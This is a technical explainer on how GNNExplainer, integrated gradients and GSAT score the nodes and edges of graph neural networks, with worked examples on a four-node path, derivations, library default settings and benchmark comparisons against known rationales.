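# GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and GSAT: how three methods explain graph neural networks and how well they recover known rationales

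## Graph neural networks and what counts as explaining one

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them, and each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges can be friendships. A GNN outputs a label or a number, which doesn't show which atoms or friendships it depended on. Explanation methods estimate this, usually by giving each node or edge a score. GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT) are three such methods. Researchers often compare new methods with these three on graphs where the part that determines the label is already known, and measure how much of that part each method finds.

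### Message passing

A GNN keeps one vector h_v for every node v. It starts with the node's features, x_v, and revises all the vectors together in a series of rounds, or layers. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight published models followed one common scheme. In each layer a message passes to v from each of its neighbours w. The message depends on the vectors at both ends and on the features of the edge, e_vw, if it has any. The network adds up the messages that arrive at v, and an update function combines the total with v's old vector:

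s_v = Σ MESSAGE(h_v, h_w, e_vw), summed over the neighbours w of v

new h_v = UPDATE(h_v, s_v)

Other GNNs aggregate messages by taking their mean or maximum instead of their sum. Every node uses the same message and update functions, so one trained network can run on graphs of any size.

After one layer, a node's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after k layers it reflects everything within k steps. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) calls this region the node's computation graph. Nothing outside it can affect a prediction at that node, so an explanation can leave out the rest of the graph.

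If the task is to label single nodes, a final function turns h_v into a prediction. Labelling a whole graph also requires pooling, which combines all the node vectors into one, often by adding them up. Nodes have no natural order, so pooling must give the same result regardless of the order in which they are listed. For a two-class problem, the final output is a logit z, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts into a probability.

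The architecture that matters most for what follows is the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN). Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, wanted to know which graphs a GNN can tell apart, and the answer turns largely on the aggregation. Take one node with two neighbours and another with three, and give every neighbour the feature 1. The mean is 1 in both cases, and so is the maximum. The sum is 2 in one case and 3 in the other. Xu and colleagues proved that no GNN of this type can separate two graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test fails to separate (an old procedure that compares graphs by relabelling their nodes again and again), and they designed GIN to reach that limit. Its update is

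new h_v = MLP((1 + ε)·h_v + Σ h_u), summed over the neighbours u of v

where MLP is a small ordinary neural network and ε is a number, fixed or learned, that sets how much the node's own vector counts against its neighbours'. GIN has no separate message function: the message is the neighbour's vector itself. A variant, GINE, handles edge features by replacing each h_u in the sum with ReLU(h_u + e_uv), where ReLU turns negative entries into 0.

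More elaborate aggregators exist, but according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), none has replaced the plain sum in routine use. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) proposed a new kind of interpretable network in *B-cos GNNs*. They used GIN or GINE as the backbone, the GNN architecture on which an explanation method runs, for all three methods in this report.

### A path of four nodes

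A small example can be worked out by hand. The graph is the path a–b–c–d, with the feature 1 on a and 0 on the other three nodes, and the network predicts a label for c. Each of its two layers replaces every node's number with twice the sum of its neighbours' numbers. After the second layer, the network subtracts 2 from the number at c. There is no MLP and no self term, so in each layer a node's new number does not depend on its old one. Each edge has a weight m between 0 and 1 that multiplies whatever passes along it in either direction.

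In the first layer only b receives anything, namely 2·m_ab·x_a. In the second, c receives 2·m_bc times the number at b, plus 2·m_cd times the number at d, which is 0. The logit is therefore

z = 4·m_ab·m_bc·x_a − 2

With all weights at 1, z is 2 and the predicted probability is 0.88. Setting either m_ab or m_bc to 0 lowers z to −2 and the probability to 0.12.

The weight of the edge cd, m_cd, does not appear in the formula. Two layers carry a feature exactly two steps, and the only two-step route that ends at c and uses cd is c–d–c, which brings back c's own feature, 0. (The full logit has a further term, 4·(m_bc² + m_cd²)·x_c, which is 0 because x_c is 0.) So z stays at 2 whatever the value of m_cd, even though d is in c's computation graph. With four layers, the 1 on a could travel a–b–c–d–c, and the weight of cd would affect z.

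The right explanation of this prediction is therefore nodes a, b and c with edges ab and bc. Nodes b and c have feature 0, but they belong in the explanation because the 1 on a has to pass through b to reach c.

The weights in this example form an edge mask, which gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that scales the messages sent along it. GNNExplainer and GSAT both use such masks. Fractional values let an optimiser change an edge's weight gradually. With m_ab at 0.5, the logit is 0 and the probability is 0.5; with m_ab and m_bc both at 0.5, the logit is −1 and the probability is 0.27. However, the network trained on graphs in which each edge was either present or absent, so these outputs describe its behaviour on inputs unlike its training data.

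Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, prove that for GIN, silencing an edge's message by giving it a weight of 0 has the same result as deleting the edge from the graph. GIN sums its messages, so a message of zero adds nothing, and no message has a coefficient that depends on which other edges exist. In their experiments, the two operations gave GIN logits that agreed to within 0.00001 on all nine datasets.

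In the path example, setting m to 0 has the same effect as deleting the edge because the layers sum their messages. This isn't true of every backbone. If the layers took means instead, b's message would count for half at c, which has two neighbours. Deleting cd would make b's message count in full and double the value at c, while setting m to 0 on cd would change nothing. An edge that carries nothing can therefore still affect an averaging network's prediction, because it is still counted in the mean.

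### Rationales and two ways of looking for them

In the path example, we can read the explanation directly from the formula. A real GNN has thousands of parameters and no formula that anyone can read, so researchers need another standard for judging explanations. They usually use a rationale, which is the set of nodes or edges that the makers of a dataset know, or declare, to determine the label. For the path, the rationale consists of nodes a, b and c and edges ab and bc.

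Some dataset makers plant the rationale by generating a random graph, attaching a motif (a small fixed pattern such as a five-node cycle), and letting the motif decide the label. Others take the rationale from science. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), who introduced GSAT in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, give the example of solubility. A molecule with a hydroxy group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) often dissolves in water. They add that such groups vary greatly in size. For example, a single chlorine atom and a group of ten carbon and nine hydrogen atoms both indicate low solubility. One molecule may also contain several groups far apart. A method that assumes the rationale is one connected piece of a fixed size is at a disadvantage on data like these.

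Methods for finding the rationale are either post-hoc or inherently interpretable. Post-hoc explainers, such as GNNExplainer and integrated gradients, explain a trained network without changing it. In an inherently interpretable model, such as GSAT, the forward pass (the computation from input to prediction) also produces the explanation. Most GNN explainers are post-hoc and explain one prediction at a time, according to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which describes GNNExplainer as one of the most popular to date.

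### Plausibility and faithfulness

A rationale is a fact about the data, while an explanation is meant to describe the network, which may have reached the right answer some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for NLP models. They use plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness for how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction. Work on GNNs uses both terms but narrows plausibility to mean agreement with the known rationale. Groß and colleagues state that the standard scores measure plausibility in this sense, not faithfulness.

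An explanation can match the rationale perfectly and still misdescribe the network. Imagine a second network that also gives c a probability of 0.88, but only because c has two neighbours. Its prediction depends on edges bc and cd, so an explanation that names ab and bc would be wrong about this network despite matching the rationale. The correct explanation, bc and cd, would score badly.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use labels supplied by people, since those labels record what the model should have done. This rule applies directly to rationale benchmarks.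 A faithful method must also be able to explain wrong predictions, and for those the rationale is a poor guide to what happened inside the network.

They are just as wary of the word "inherently". In their view, a claim that a model is interpretable by design should be verified with the same tests as a post-hoc method. Attention weights, which many networks use to scale parts of their input, were accepted as built-in explanations until several studies cast doubt on them. Work on graphs supports this caution. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, cite work showing that GNNs which first extract a subgraph and then classify it, the family to which GSAT belongs, can be unfaithful too.

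Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be strictly faithful, because an explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and so leaves something out. They prefer to measure faithfulness by degree, for a given task or kind of input. For GNNs, the common tests remove parts of the graph and measure how much the output changes.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

GNNExplainer and GSAT both have objectives based on information theory, and three definitions are enough to understand them. All logarithms below are natural.

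Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity Y is:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y)·log P(y)

The entropy of a two-class prediction is highest, 0.69, when both labels are equally likely. Low entropy does not show which label the network predicts. The path network's prediction of 0.88 has an entropy of 0.37. Removing the edge ab lowers the probability to 0.12, but the entropy is still 0.37 because the opposite label now has a probability of 0.88.

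Mutual information measures how much knowledge of one quantity, X, reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y)·log[P(x, y) / (P(x)·P(y))] = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains in Y once X is known. The mutual information is 0 if X and Y are independent, and it equals H(Y) if X determines Y. In work on explanations, X is typically a subgraph and Y is the label or the network's prediction.

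The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution P departs from a second distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y)·log[P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence is 0 only if the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. With the path network's probability of 0.88 as P and even odds as Q, it is 0.33. Swapping P and Q gives 0.43.

### Why these three methods

Groß and colleagues chose GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and GSAT because they span the main families of GNN explanation. GNNExplainer optimises a mask for one prediction at a time. Integrated gradients takes the rate at which the output changes with each input feature and accumulates it along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. GSAT is interpretable by design because it trains the classifier together with a component that assigns each edge a probability of staying in the graph.

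Researchers also disagree about which of these families is suitable for explaining graph neural networks. In 2019, Ying and colleagues argued that gradient methods were unsuitable for graphs because an edge is either present or absent, and the gradient with respect to it can be very large, but only over a tiny interval. Three years later, Miao and colleagues criticized post-hoc methods in general. They argued that an explainer that must work with a fixed network inherits whatever that network happened to learn, and that its results vary from one training run to another. Researchers still use both kinds of method. Di Mauro and colleagues built their 2026 study on integrated gradients and repeated it with GNNExplainer.

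The three methods score different parts of a graph, which complicates any comparison. GNNExplainer and GSAT score edges. Integrated gradients usually scores node features, and adding up a node's feature scores gives a score for the node. Comparing all three on nodes first requires a rule for calculating a node's score from the scores of its edges.

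## GNNExplainer: learning a mask for one prediction

Given a trained network and one of its predictions, such as a node's label, GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph and a few node features that are enough for the network to make the same prediction. A graph has too many subgraphs to try them all, so Ying and colleagues replaced the search with a problem that gradient descent can solve. This required several approximations, which account for some of the method's weaknesses.

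### From mutual information to a loss

Let G_S be a subgraph of the node's computation graph, X_S the features of the nodes in it, and Y the label that the network predicts. The method looks for the subgraph that maximises

I(G_S, X_S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S)

subject to a limit K_M on its size. The network is fixed, so H(Y) is a constant, and maximising the mutual information amounts to minimising the other term. For one given subgraph, that term is simply the entropy of the network's prediction when it runs on the subgraph alone. By this definition, a good explanation is a small subgraph on which the network is confident.

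However, deleting edges can reverse a prediction without making it less confident. In the path example, deleting the edge ab reverses the prediction but leaves the entropy at 0.37. The loss at the end of the derivation removes this problem.

The next difficulty is the number of subgraphs. With 100 edges there are 2^100 of them, or about 10^30. Ying and colleagues therefore relax the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. They let the entries for existing edges take any value between 0 and 1, and interpret each value as the probability that the edge is present, independently of the others. The task is now to minimise the average entropy over random subgraphs:

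min E[H(Y | G_S, X_S)]

Estimating this average would mean running the network on many subgraphs. Ying and colleagues instead run it once, on the average graph, where each edge has a weight equal to its probability:

min H(Y | E[G_S], X_S)

The GNNExplainer paper justifies this step with Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a convex function to its value at the average. It describes the new quantity as an upper bound on the old one if the function is convex, but acknowledges that neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. (The inequality gives a lower bound for a convex function, and an upper bound only for a concave one.) The paper defends the step with the empirical finding that, with suitable penalties, the optimisation often ended in a local minimum that gave a good explanation.

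The path shows how large the gap can be. Suppose ab and bc are each present with probability 0.5. Every possible subgraph gives c a probability of either 0.88 or 0.12, so the average entropy is 0.37. On the average graph, with both weights at 0.5, the probability is 0.27 and the entropy is 0.58.

The last step replaces entropy with cross-entropy, which depends on the label y. M is a matrix of unrestricted real numbers, σ is the sigmoid function, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry:

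min over M of −log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X)

The sigmoid keeps every weight between 0 and 1, and multiplying by the adjacency matrix A prevents the mask from adding edges that do not exist. If y is the label the network predicted, the mask explains why the network predicted it. Users can also set y to another label to find out which edges would move the prediction towards that label. GNNExplainer still computes the loss on the average graph rather than on real subgraphs. With ab and bc at 0.5, this loss is 1.31, while the average loss over the real subgraphs is 1.63.

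### Features, penalties and the final subgraph

A second mask, F, selects features. In the paper it has one entry per feature, which applies to all nodes. Setting a feature to 0 is a poor test of its importance if its value is already close to 0, because the input hardly changes. Ying and colleagues therefore replace a masked feature with a value drawn from the data:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

Here Z is the random draw. An entry of 1 in F keeps the real value, and an entry of 0 replaces it with the drawn one. All the randomness is in Z, so gradients can pass through the formula to F. This is called the reparametrisation trick. The implementation in PyTorch Geometric, a popular GNN library (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*), omits Z and multiplies the features by the mask, so it has the weakness that the draw was meant to remove.

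Two penalties shape the edge mask. One is proportional to the sum of the weights and favours small explanations. The other is the entropy of each weight, which is highest at 0.5 and falls to 0 at either end, so it pushes the weights towards a clear yes or no. Writing m_e for the weight of edge e, the edge part of PyTorch Geometric's loss is

L = −log P(y) + α·Σ m_e + β·mean[−m_e·log m_e − (1 − m_e)·log(1 − m_e)]

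The feature mask has its own pair of penalties.

After the optimisation, every edge has a score between 0 and 1. To turn the scores into a subgraph, Ying and colleagues use the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least size K_M. They keep only the connected piece that contains the explained node, because the known rationales in their datasets were all connected. If the task is to label a whole graph, they keep the largest connected piece, which would discard part of any rationale made up of separate groups of atoms. Researchers who compare the scores directly with a rationale can skip these steps.

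### The algorithm and its settings

The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Run the trained network on the full graph and record the predicted label y.
2. Draw a random starting value in M for each edge, and in F for each feature.
3. Apply the sigmoid to both masks, scale the messages and features accordingly, and run the network again.
4. Compute the loss, which is −log P(y) plus the penalties.
5. Update M and F by gradient descent, leaving the network's own parameters alone.
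6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.
7. Output the edge and feature scores or, if the user wants a subgraph, apply the threshold.

GNNExplainer has to optimise a new mask for each prediction. Ying and colleagues considered this acceptable because their computation graphs had fewer than 100 nodes. PGExplainer, a later, related method, instead trains one small network that produces masks for all predictions, and GraphMask learns a separate mask for each layer.

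Ying et al. (2019) also stated that GNNExplainer works for any message-passing GNN and can explain predictions of links as well as labels, but some architectures need adjustment. Patel and Ganguly (2026), in *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging*, applied it to networks that classify sprays of particles from the Large Hadron Collider. One of these networks rebuilds its graph at every layer, so they had to freeze the graph to get a fixed set of edges to mask.

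By default, DIG, a library for graph research, uses much smaller edge penalties than PyTorch Geometric. DGL, another GNN library, has the same defaults as PyTorch Geometric.

| Setting | Ying and colleagues | PyTorch Geometric | DIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rounds | 100–300 | 100 | 100 |
| Edge size penalty (α) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Edge entropy penalty (β) | not listed | 1.0 | 0.001 |
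| Feature size penalty | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Feature entropy penalty | not listed | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The paper also lists a penalty, with a weight of 0.5, based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the nodes are connected. PyTorch Geometric has no such term. Two studies that report results for "GNNExplainer" may therefore have minimised different losses.

### Working through the path example

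Suppose all three edges of the path start with a weight of 0.5. The logit is −1, the probability of the predicted label is 0.27, and the loss without penalties is 1.31. Its gradient with respect to m_ab is

−(1 − 0.27)·4·m_bc = −0.73·2 = −1.46

The gradient for bc is the same. A negative gradient means a higher weight lowers the loss, so gradient descent raises both weights. The size penalty opposes this with a gradient of only 0.005.

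For cd the gradient is 0, because m_cd does not appear in the formula for the logit. Only the penalties can move it, and their combined gradient is

α − (β/|E|)·log[m_cd / (1 − m_cd)]

where |E| is the number of edges. The entropy term pushes the weight towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer, and the size term moves the tipping point slightly above 0.5. With α at 0.005 and β at 1, the tipping point is 0.504. If cd happens to start at 0.6, it will drift towards 1, and the explanation will include an edge that has no effect on the prediction.

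The outcome depends on the penalties and the size of the graph. In a graph with 100 edges, the same weights put the tipping point at 0.62, so an irrelevant edge that starts at 0.6 drifts towards 0. With DIG's values for α and β, the same formula puts the tipping point at 0.95 even with three edges.

PyTorch Geometric handles this case by recording which edges have a gradient of exactly 0 in the first round and leaving them out of the penalties. It applies the same filter when it outputs the final mask. But an edge with a very small gradient passes the filter, and the penalties can still determine its score.

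Starting values can also affect the edges that matter. The gradient on ab is proportional to m_bc, and the gradient on bc to m_ab, so each gradient is small while the other edge's mask value is low. If ab and bc both start at 0.15, with α at 0.005 and β at 1, the penalties outweigh the loss and push both towards 0. The optimisation then ends with an empty explanation, although keeping both edges would give a much lower loss.

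The number of rounds matters too. Ying and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, as does PyTorch Geometric. Adam changes each entry of M by roughly the learning rate per round while the entry's gradient stays steady. One hundred rounds at 0.01 therefore change an entry by about 1, which takes an edge from 0.5 to only about 0.7. In PyTorch Geometric, M's starting values have a standard deviation of √(2/N) for a graph of N nodes, or 0.71 for the path. An edge that starts one standard deviation below the mean, at 0.33, would rise to about 0.57, which is still below the 0.67 where an edge one standard deviation above the mean starts. The spread is smaller on larger graphs (0.14 for 100 nodes), so the random start should matter most for small graphs such as molecules.

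### The 2019 experiments

Ying and colleagues tested the method on four node-classification datasets with planted motifs. In BA-Shapes, they attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes, then added random edges as noise. A node's label says whether it is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. BA-Community joins two such graphs and gives the nodes features, and its labels also depend on which graph a node belongs to. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid attach six-node cycles and three-by-three grids, respectively, to a binary tree.

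Ying and colleagues trained one GNN for each dataset, to at least 95% accuracy, and compared GNNExplainer with two simpler methods. The gradient method scores an edge by the gradient of the GNN's loss with respect to the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix. The attention method scores an edge by the weight that a graph attention network learns for it, averaged over the layers. This required training a different network, so the attention scores describe a different model. They did not test integrated gradients.

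They measured how well the scores separated the edges of the motif from the other edges:

| Dataset | Planted motif | Attention | Gradient | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | house | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.925 |
| BA-Community | house | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.836 |
| Tree-Cycles | six-node cycle | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| Tree-Grid | 3 × 3 grid | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.875 |

GNNExplainer came first on all four datasets. The paper reports an average improvement of 17.1% and a maximum of 43.0%, but these are relative gains, and the comparison includes the weaker attention method. The 43.0% gain is over attention on Tree-Grid. Over the gradient method alone, the average gain is about 13%, and on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles it is less than 5%. A single gradient therefore recovered most of the motif on those two datasets, even though Ying and colleagues considered gradient methods unsuitable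 for graphs.

The GNNExplainer paper also gives examples from two real datasets, but no accuracy figures for them. In MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and the groups NH2 and NO2, which chemists associate with mutations. In question-and-answer threads from Reddit, it picked out two or three users who had each replied to many others. These examples are plausible, but there are too few to show how often the method succeeds.

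### When the mask follows the sign of the gradient

He, Mishne and colleagues (2025) showed in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that under certain conditions GNNExplainer does little more than check whether each edge's gradient is positive or negative. This may explain its narrow margin over plain gradients.

Their proofs concern a network that sums its messages, has no bias terms, and chooses between two classes. If it has a single linear layer, the mutual information is highest for the subgraph of exactly the edges whose messages raise the logit of the predicted class. For deeper networks, they consider one edge at a time. The best weight for the edge is 1 if raising its weight increases the logit at every value from 0 to 1, and 0 if doing so lowers the logit at every value, regardless of the size of the effect.

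The path satisfies this condition because the gradient of the logit with respect to m_ab is 4·m_bc, which is positive for any m_ab as long as bc has some weight. He et al. also found that, with the size penalty, the optimiser keeps an edge only if its benefit exceeds α, and that the entropy penalty mainly speeds up a movement that the rest of the loss has already started.

They then built a simple alternative, Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. It needs one backward pass through the network instead of 100 rounds of optimisation. They compared the two methods' scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the scores are proportional.

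In the first experiment, each graph had 2,000 nodes: ten red, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network learned to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. He and colleagues switched off GNNExplainer's entropy penalty and raised the learning rate to 0.5 so that the mask would converge. With these settings, the similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.998.

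The same experiment showed that GNNExplainer does not distinguish evidence against a prediction from irrelevant edges. If the network predicts red, a blue neighbour counts against the prediction and a grey neighbour is irrelevant, but GNNExplainer gives both edges a score near 0. Raw gradients do separate them, because the gradient is negative for blue and close to 0 for grey. He and colleagues addressed this by running GNNExplainer again with the opposite label as the target and subtracting the second set of scores from the first. The resulting scores had a similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients.

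In a harder task, a four-layer network predicted how many steps a node was from the nearest of 50 infected nodes in a random graph of 1,000 nodes. With PyTorch Geometric's penalties and a learning rate of 0.003, the similarity fell to 0.847.

He and colleagues also trained three architectures, including GIN, with one to five layers on eight real datasets, and tested how often the condition in their proof held. They lowered the weight of each edge from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and checked whether its gradient changed sign. The sign changed for only a small percentage of edges in node classification but for almost all edges in graph classification, so the proof does not cover graph classification. The graph classification masks still resembled Positive Gradients. He and colleagues attribute this to the penalties and to more gradients flipping from positive to negative than the reverse in most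 networks.

These results explain what GNNExplainer computes even when the network is inaccurate, as some were. A two-layer GIN, for example, labelled only 24% of the nodes correctly on one dataset of web pages. The proofs treat edges separately, so they don't cover cases where two edges, ab and bc, each matter only if the other is present. Ying and colleagues had designed the mask for such cases, giving the example of an edge that matters only if another path completes a cycle. For node classification, at least, the evidence suggests that optimising all the edges together often changes little.

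### Unfamiliar graphs and a fixed network

GNNExplainer scores a subgraph by running the network on it, but the network was trained on complete graphs. Its output on a graph with half-weight edges, or on a fragment of a molecule, may be arbitrary. Miao and colleagues raise this objection in arguing for GSAT. They note that a subgraph can contain everything needed to determine the label, yet the network can fail to use that information because the subgraph looks unlike its training data. Minimizing the loss then moves the mask away from the correct subgraph.

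The GSAT paper describes post-hoc explanation as a one-step projection. The first stage trains a network with no limit on how much of the graph it uses. The second freezes that network and looks for the restricted input that loses the least information about the label. If the network relies on scattered details, no mask can change that. GSAT trains the network and the edge selection together, so each can adapt to the other.

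As evidence, Miao and colleagues trained networks from ten random seeds on each of two datasets, MUTAG and BA-2Motifs, which has planted motifs. The networks all reached accuracies near 90% on MUTAG and 100% on BA-2Motifs, but the quality of the post-hoc explanations varied widely from seed to seed. On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's loss stayed high and it recovered the motif poorly, which fits the claim that the network could not make proper use of the subgraphs. Training an explainer for longer can also make its explanations worse. On MUTAG, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations in the first five to ten passes through the data, then got worse as their loss continued to fall, so a user without a known rationale to check against would not know when to stop.

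Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that the purpose is to explain an existing network. Miao and colleagues measure success by how much the subgraph reveals about the true label, which tests what it captures about the data, whereas GNNExplainer targets the predicted label in order to explain the network. If two training runs produce networks that rely on different edges, their explanations should differ, and an explainer that returned the planted motif both times would be wrong about at least one network. A chemist who wants to know which atoms cause mutations has reason to prefer joint training, but an engineer auditing a network already in use can't replace it.

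This reply is convincing about the one-step projection, but it does not address the problem of unfamiliar graphs. An engineer wants to know how the network processed the complete graph, and the network's behaviour on half-weight edges may be misleading about that too. The reply also does not excuse variation caused by the explainer's random starting mask. Running GNNExplainer several times on the same network with different starting masks would separate this variation from differences between networks.

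### Small changes to the graph

Explanations can also change when the network and its prediction stay the same. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, designed attacks that alter a few edges of a graph so that the network still predicts correctly but the explainer returns a drastically different explanation. Their attacker has limited knowledge of the explainer. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) describes a stronger attacker, with full access, who optimises the changes against PGExplainer. The altered graphs also misled GNNExplainer, which the attacker had not targeted.

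However, an explanation can change and still be correct. Adding the edge ad to the path lets the 1 on node a also reach c in two steps through d. The prediction stays the same, and its probability rises from 0.88 to above 0.99. But cd, which had no effect before, now matters as much as bc, so a faithful explanation would have to change. An attack shows that an explainer is at fault only if it preserves both the prediction and the computation behind it, and it is much harder to verify that the computation is preserved.

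## Integrated gradients on graphs

Integrated gradients always returns the same scores for a given network, input and reference input, because it has no mask to optimise and no random start. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it for neural networks in general and tried it on images, text and molecules. On a graph, the user must decide which quantities to vary and what uninformative graph to use as the reference input. These decisions can determine whether the method finds the rationale.

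### From one gradient to many

A gradient measures how fast the output changes at a single point, so it is misleading where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though increasing x from 0 raised the output to 1.

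Integrated gradients follows a straight line from an uninformative reference input x′ (the literature calls it the baseline) to the real input x, and accumulates the gradient along the way. For a network with output F, the score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂F(x′ + t·(x − x′))/∂x_i dt, integrated from t = 0 to t = 1

In the example, with x′ at 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

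The integral answers part of Ying and colleagues' objection to gradients on graphs, because it includes even a tiny interval where the gradient is very large. In practice, however, software replaces the integral with a sum over K points on the line, and a sum with too few points can step over a narrow spike:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/K) · Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/K)·(x − x′))/∂x_i, summed over k = 1, …, K

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. For a highly nonlinear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, about the same as one round of GNNExplainer. Unlike GNNExplainer's rounds, the steps don't depend on each other, so they can run in a batch.

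### Three axioms

It is hard to test an explanation method by experiment, because a strange explanation may come from a fault in the network rather than in the method. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore began with properties that any method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference input differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
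- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the example shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass scores backwards through the layers, fail implementation invariance. Integrated gradients satisfies it because the gradients of F depend only on the function that the network computes. Completeness follows from the chain rule in one line:

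Σ IG_i = ∫ ∇F(x′ + t·(x − x′))·(x − x′) dt = ∫ (d/dt) F(x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt = F(x) − F(x′)

Sensitivity follows from completeness. A feature that equals its reference value scores 0 because its score is multiplied by x_i − x′_i, so if only one feature differs, it receives the whole change in the output. Completeness also helps check the calculation, because if the scores do not add up to the change in the output, the sum that approximates the integral needs more steps.

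The proof requires F to have a gradient at almost every point of the line. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the condition in the 2017 paper was too weak, and prove completeness under a stricter one that common networks can meet. The function max(x₁, x₂) fails the stricter condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are tied at every point and neither partial derivative exists. The same can happen in a GNN that takes the maximum over neighbours. Two neighbours with identical features stay tied along the whole line from a reference input of zero, so the scores depend on how the software breaks ties. GIN's aggregation avoids this problem because it sums over neighbours.

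### The uniqueness claim

Path methods accumulate gradients along any path from x′ to x, straight or not. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods satisfy four axioms: implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of networks are the same weighted sum of their scores. Dummy means that a feature that never affects the output gets a score of 0. They then claimed that integrated gradients, which uses the straight line, is the only path method that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values.

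Both claims are false as stated. The claim about path methods relies on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a joint project, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither restriction applies to neural networks. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) give a counterexample, a method whose path doubles back on itself. It satisfies all four axioms but can give a negative score even when the output never falls as any feature rises, which no average of paths that move only forwards can do. They repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, that rules out negative scores in such cases.

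Lerma and Lucas disproved the claim about the straight line. The symmetry condition applies only when two features start at the same value and end at the same value, so a path that is straight in those cases can curve in all others and still satisfy it. They admit their example is artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give new conditions under which integrated gradients is unique. Among path methods that move only forwards, it is the only one that satisfies the symmetry condition and gives the same scores after a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They also prove uniqueness under other sets of axioms, but doubt that any single method is best for every purpose.

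Their doubt is reasonable, because the axioms do not settle every case. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with reference input (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole score to x₁, which is the smaller value along the path between them. The Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the features could switch from their reference values to their real ones, gives each feature half. The axioms also do not specify which inputs of a GNN to treat as features.

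### Node features, edge weights or both

A GNN's output depends on node features and edge weights, and a user can integrate gradients over either or both. The explanation depends heavily on this choice. Consider, for example, the path a–b–c–d, where a has feature 1, the other nodes have feature 0, and the logit is z = 4·m_ab·m_bc·x_a − 2.

Integrating over edge weights keeps the features fixed and raises all three weights together from 0 to 1, so that each equals t. The gradient with respect to m_ab is 4·m_bc, or 4t, which integrates to a score of 2 for edge ab. Edge bc also scores 2, and cd scores 0. The total is 4, which equals z(1) − z(0) = 2 − (−2). The plain gradient at the real input would give ab and bc 4 each, a total of 8. The approximate sum gives ab and bc 2.1 each with 20 steps, which is 5% too high, and 2.02 each with 100 steps.

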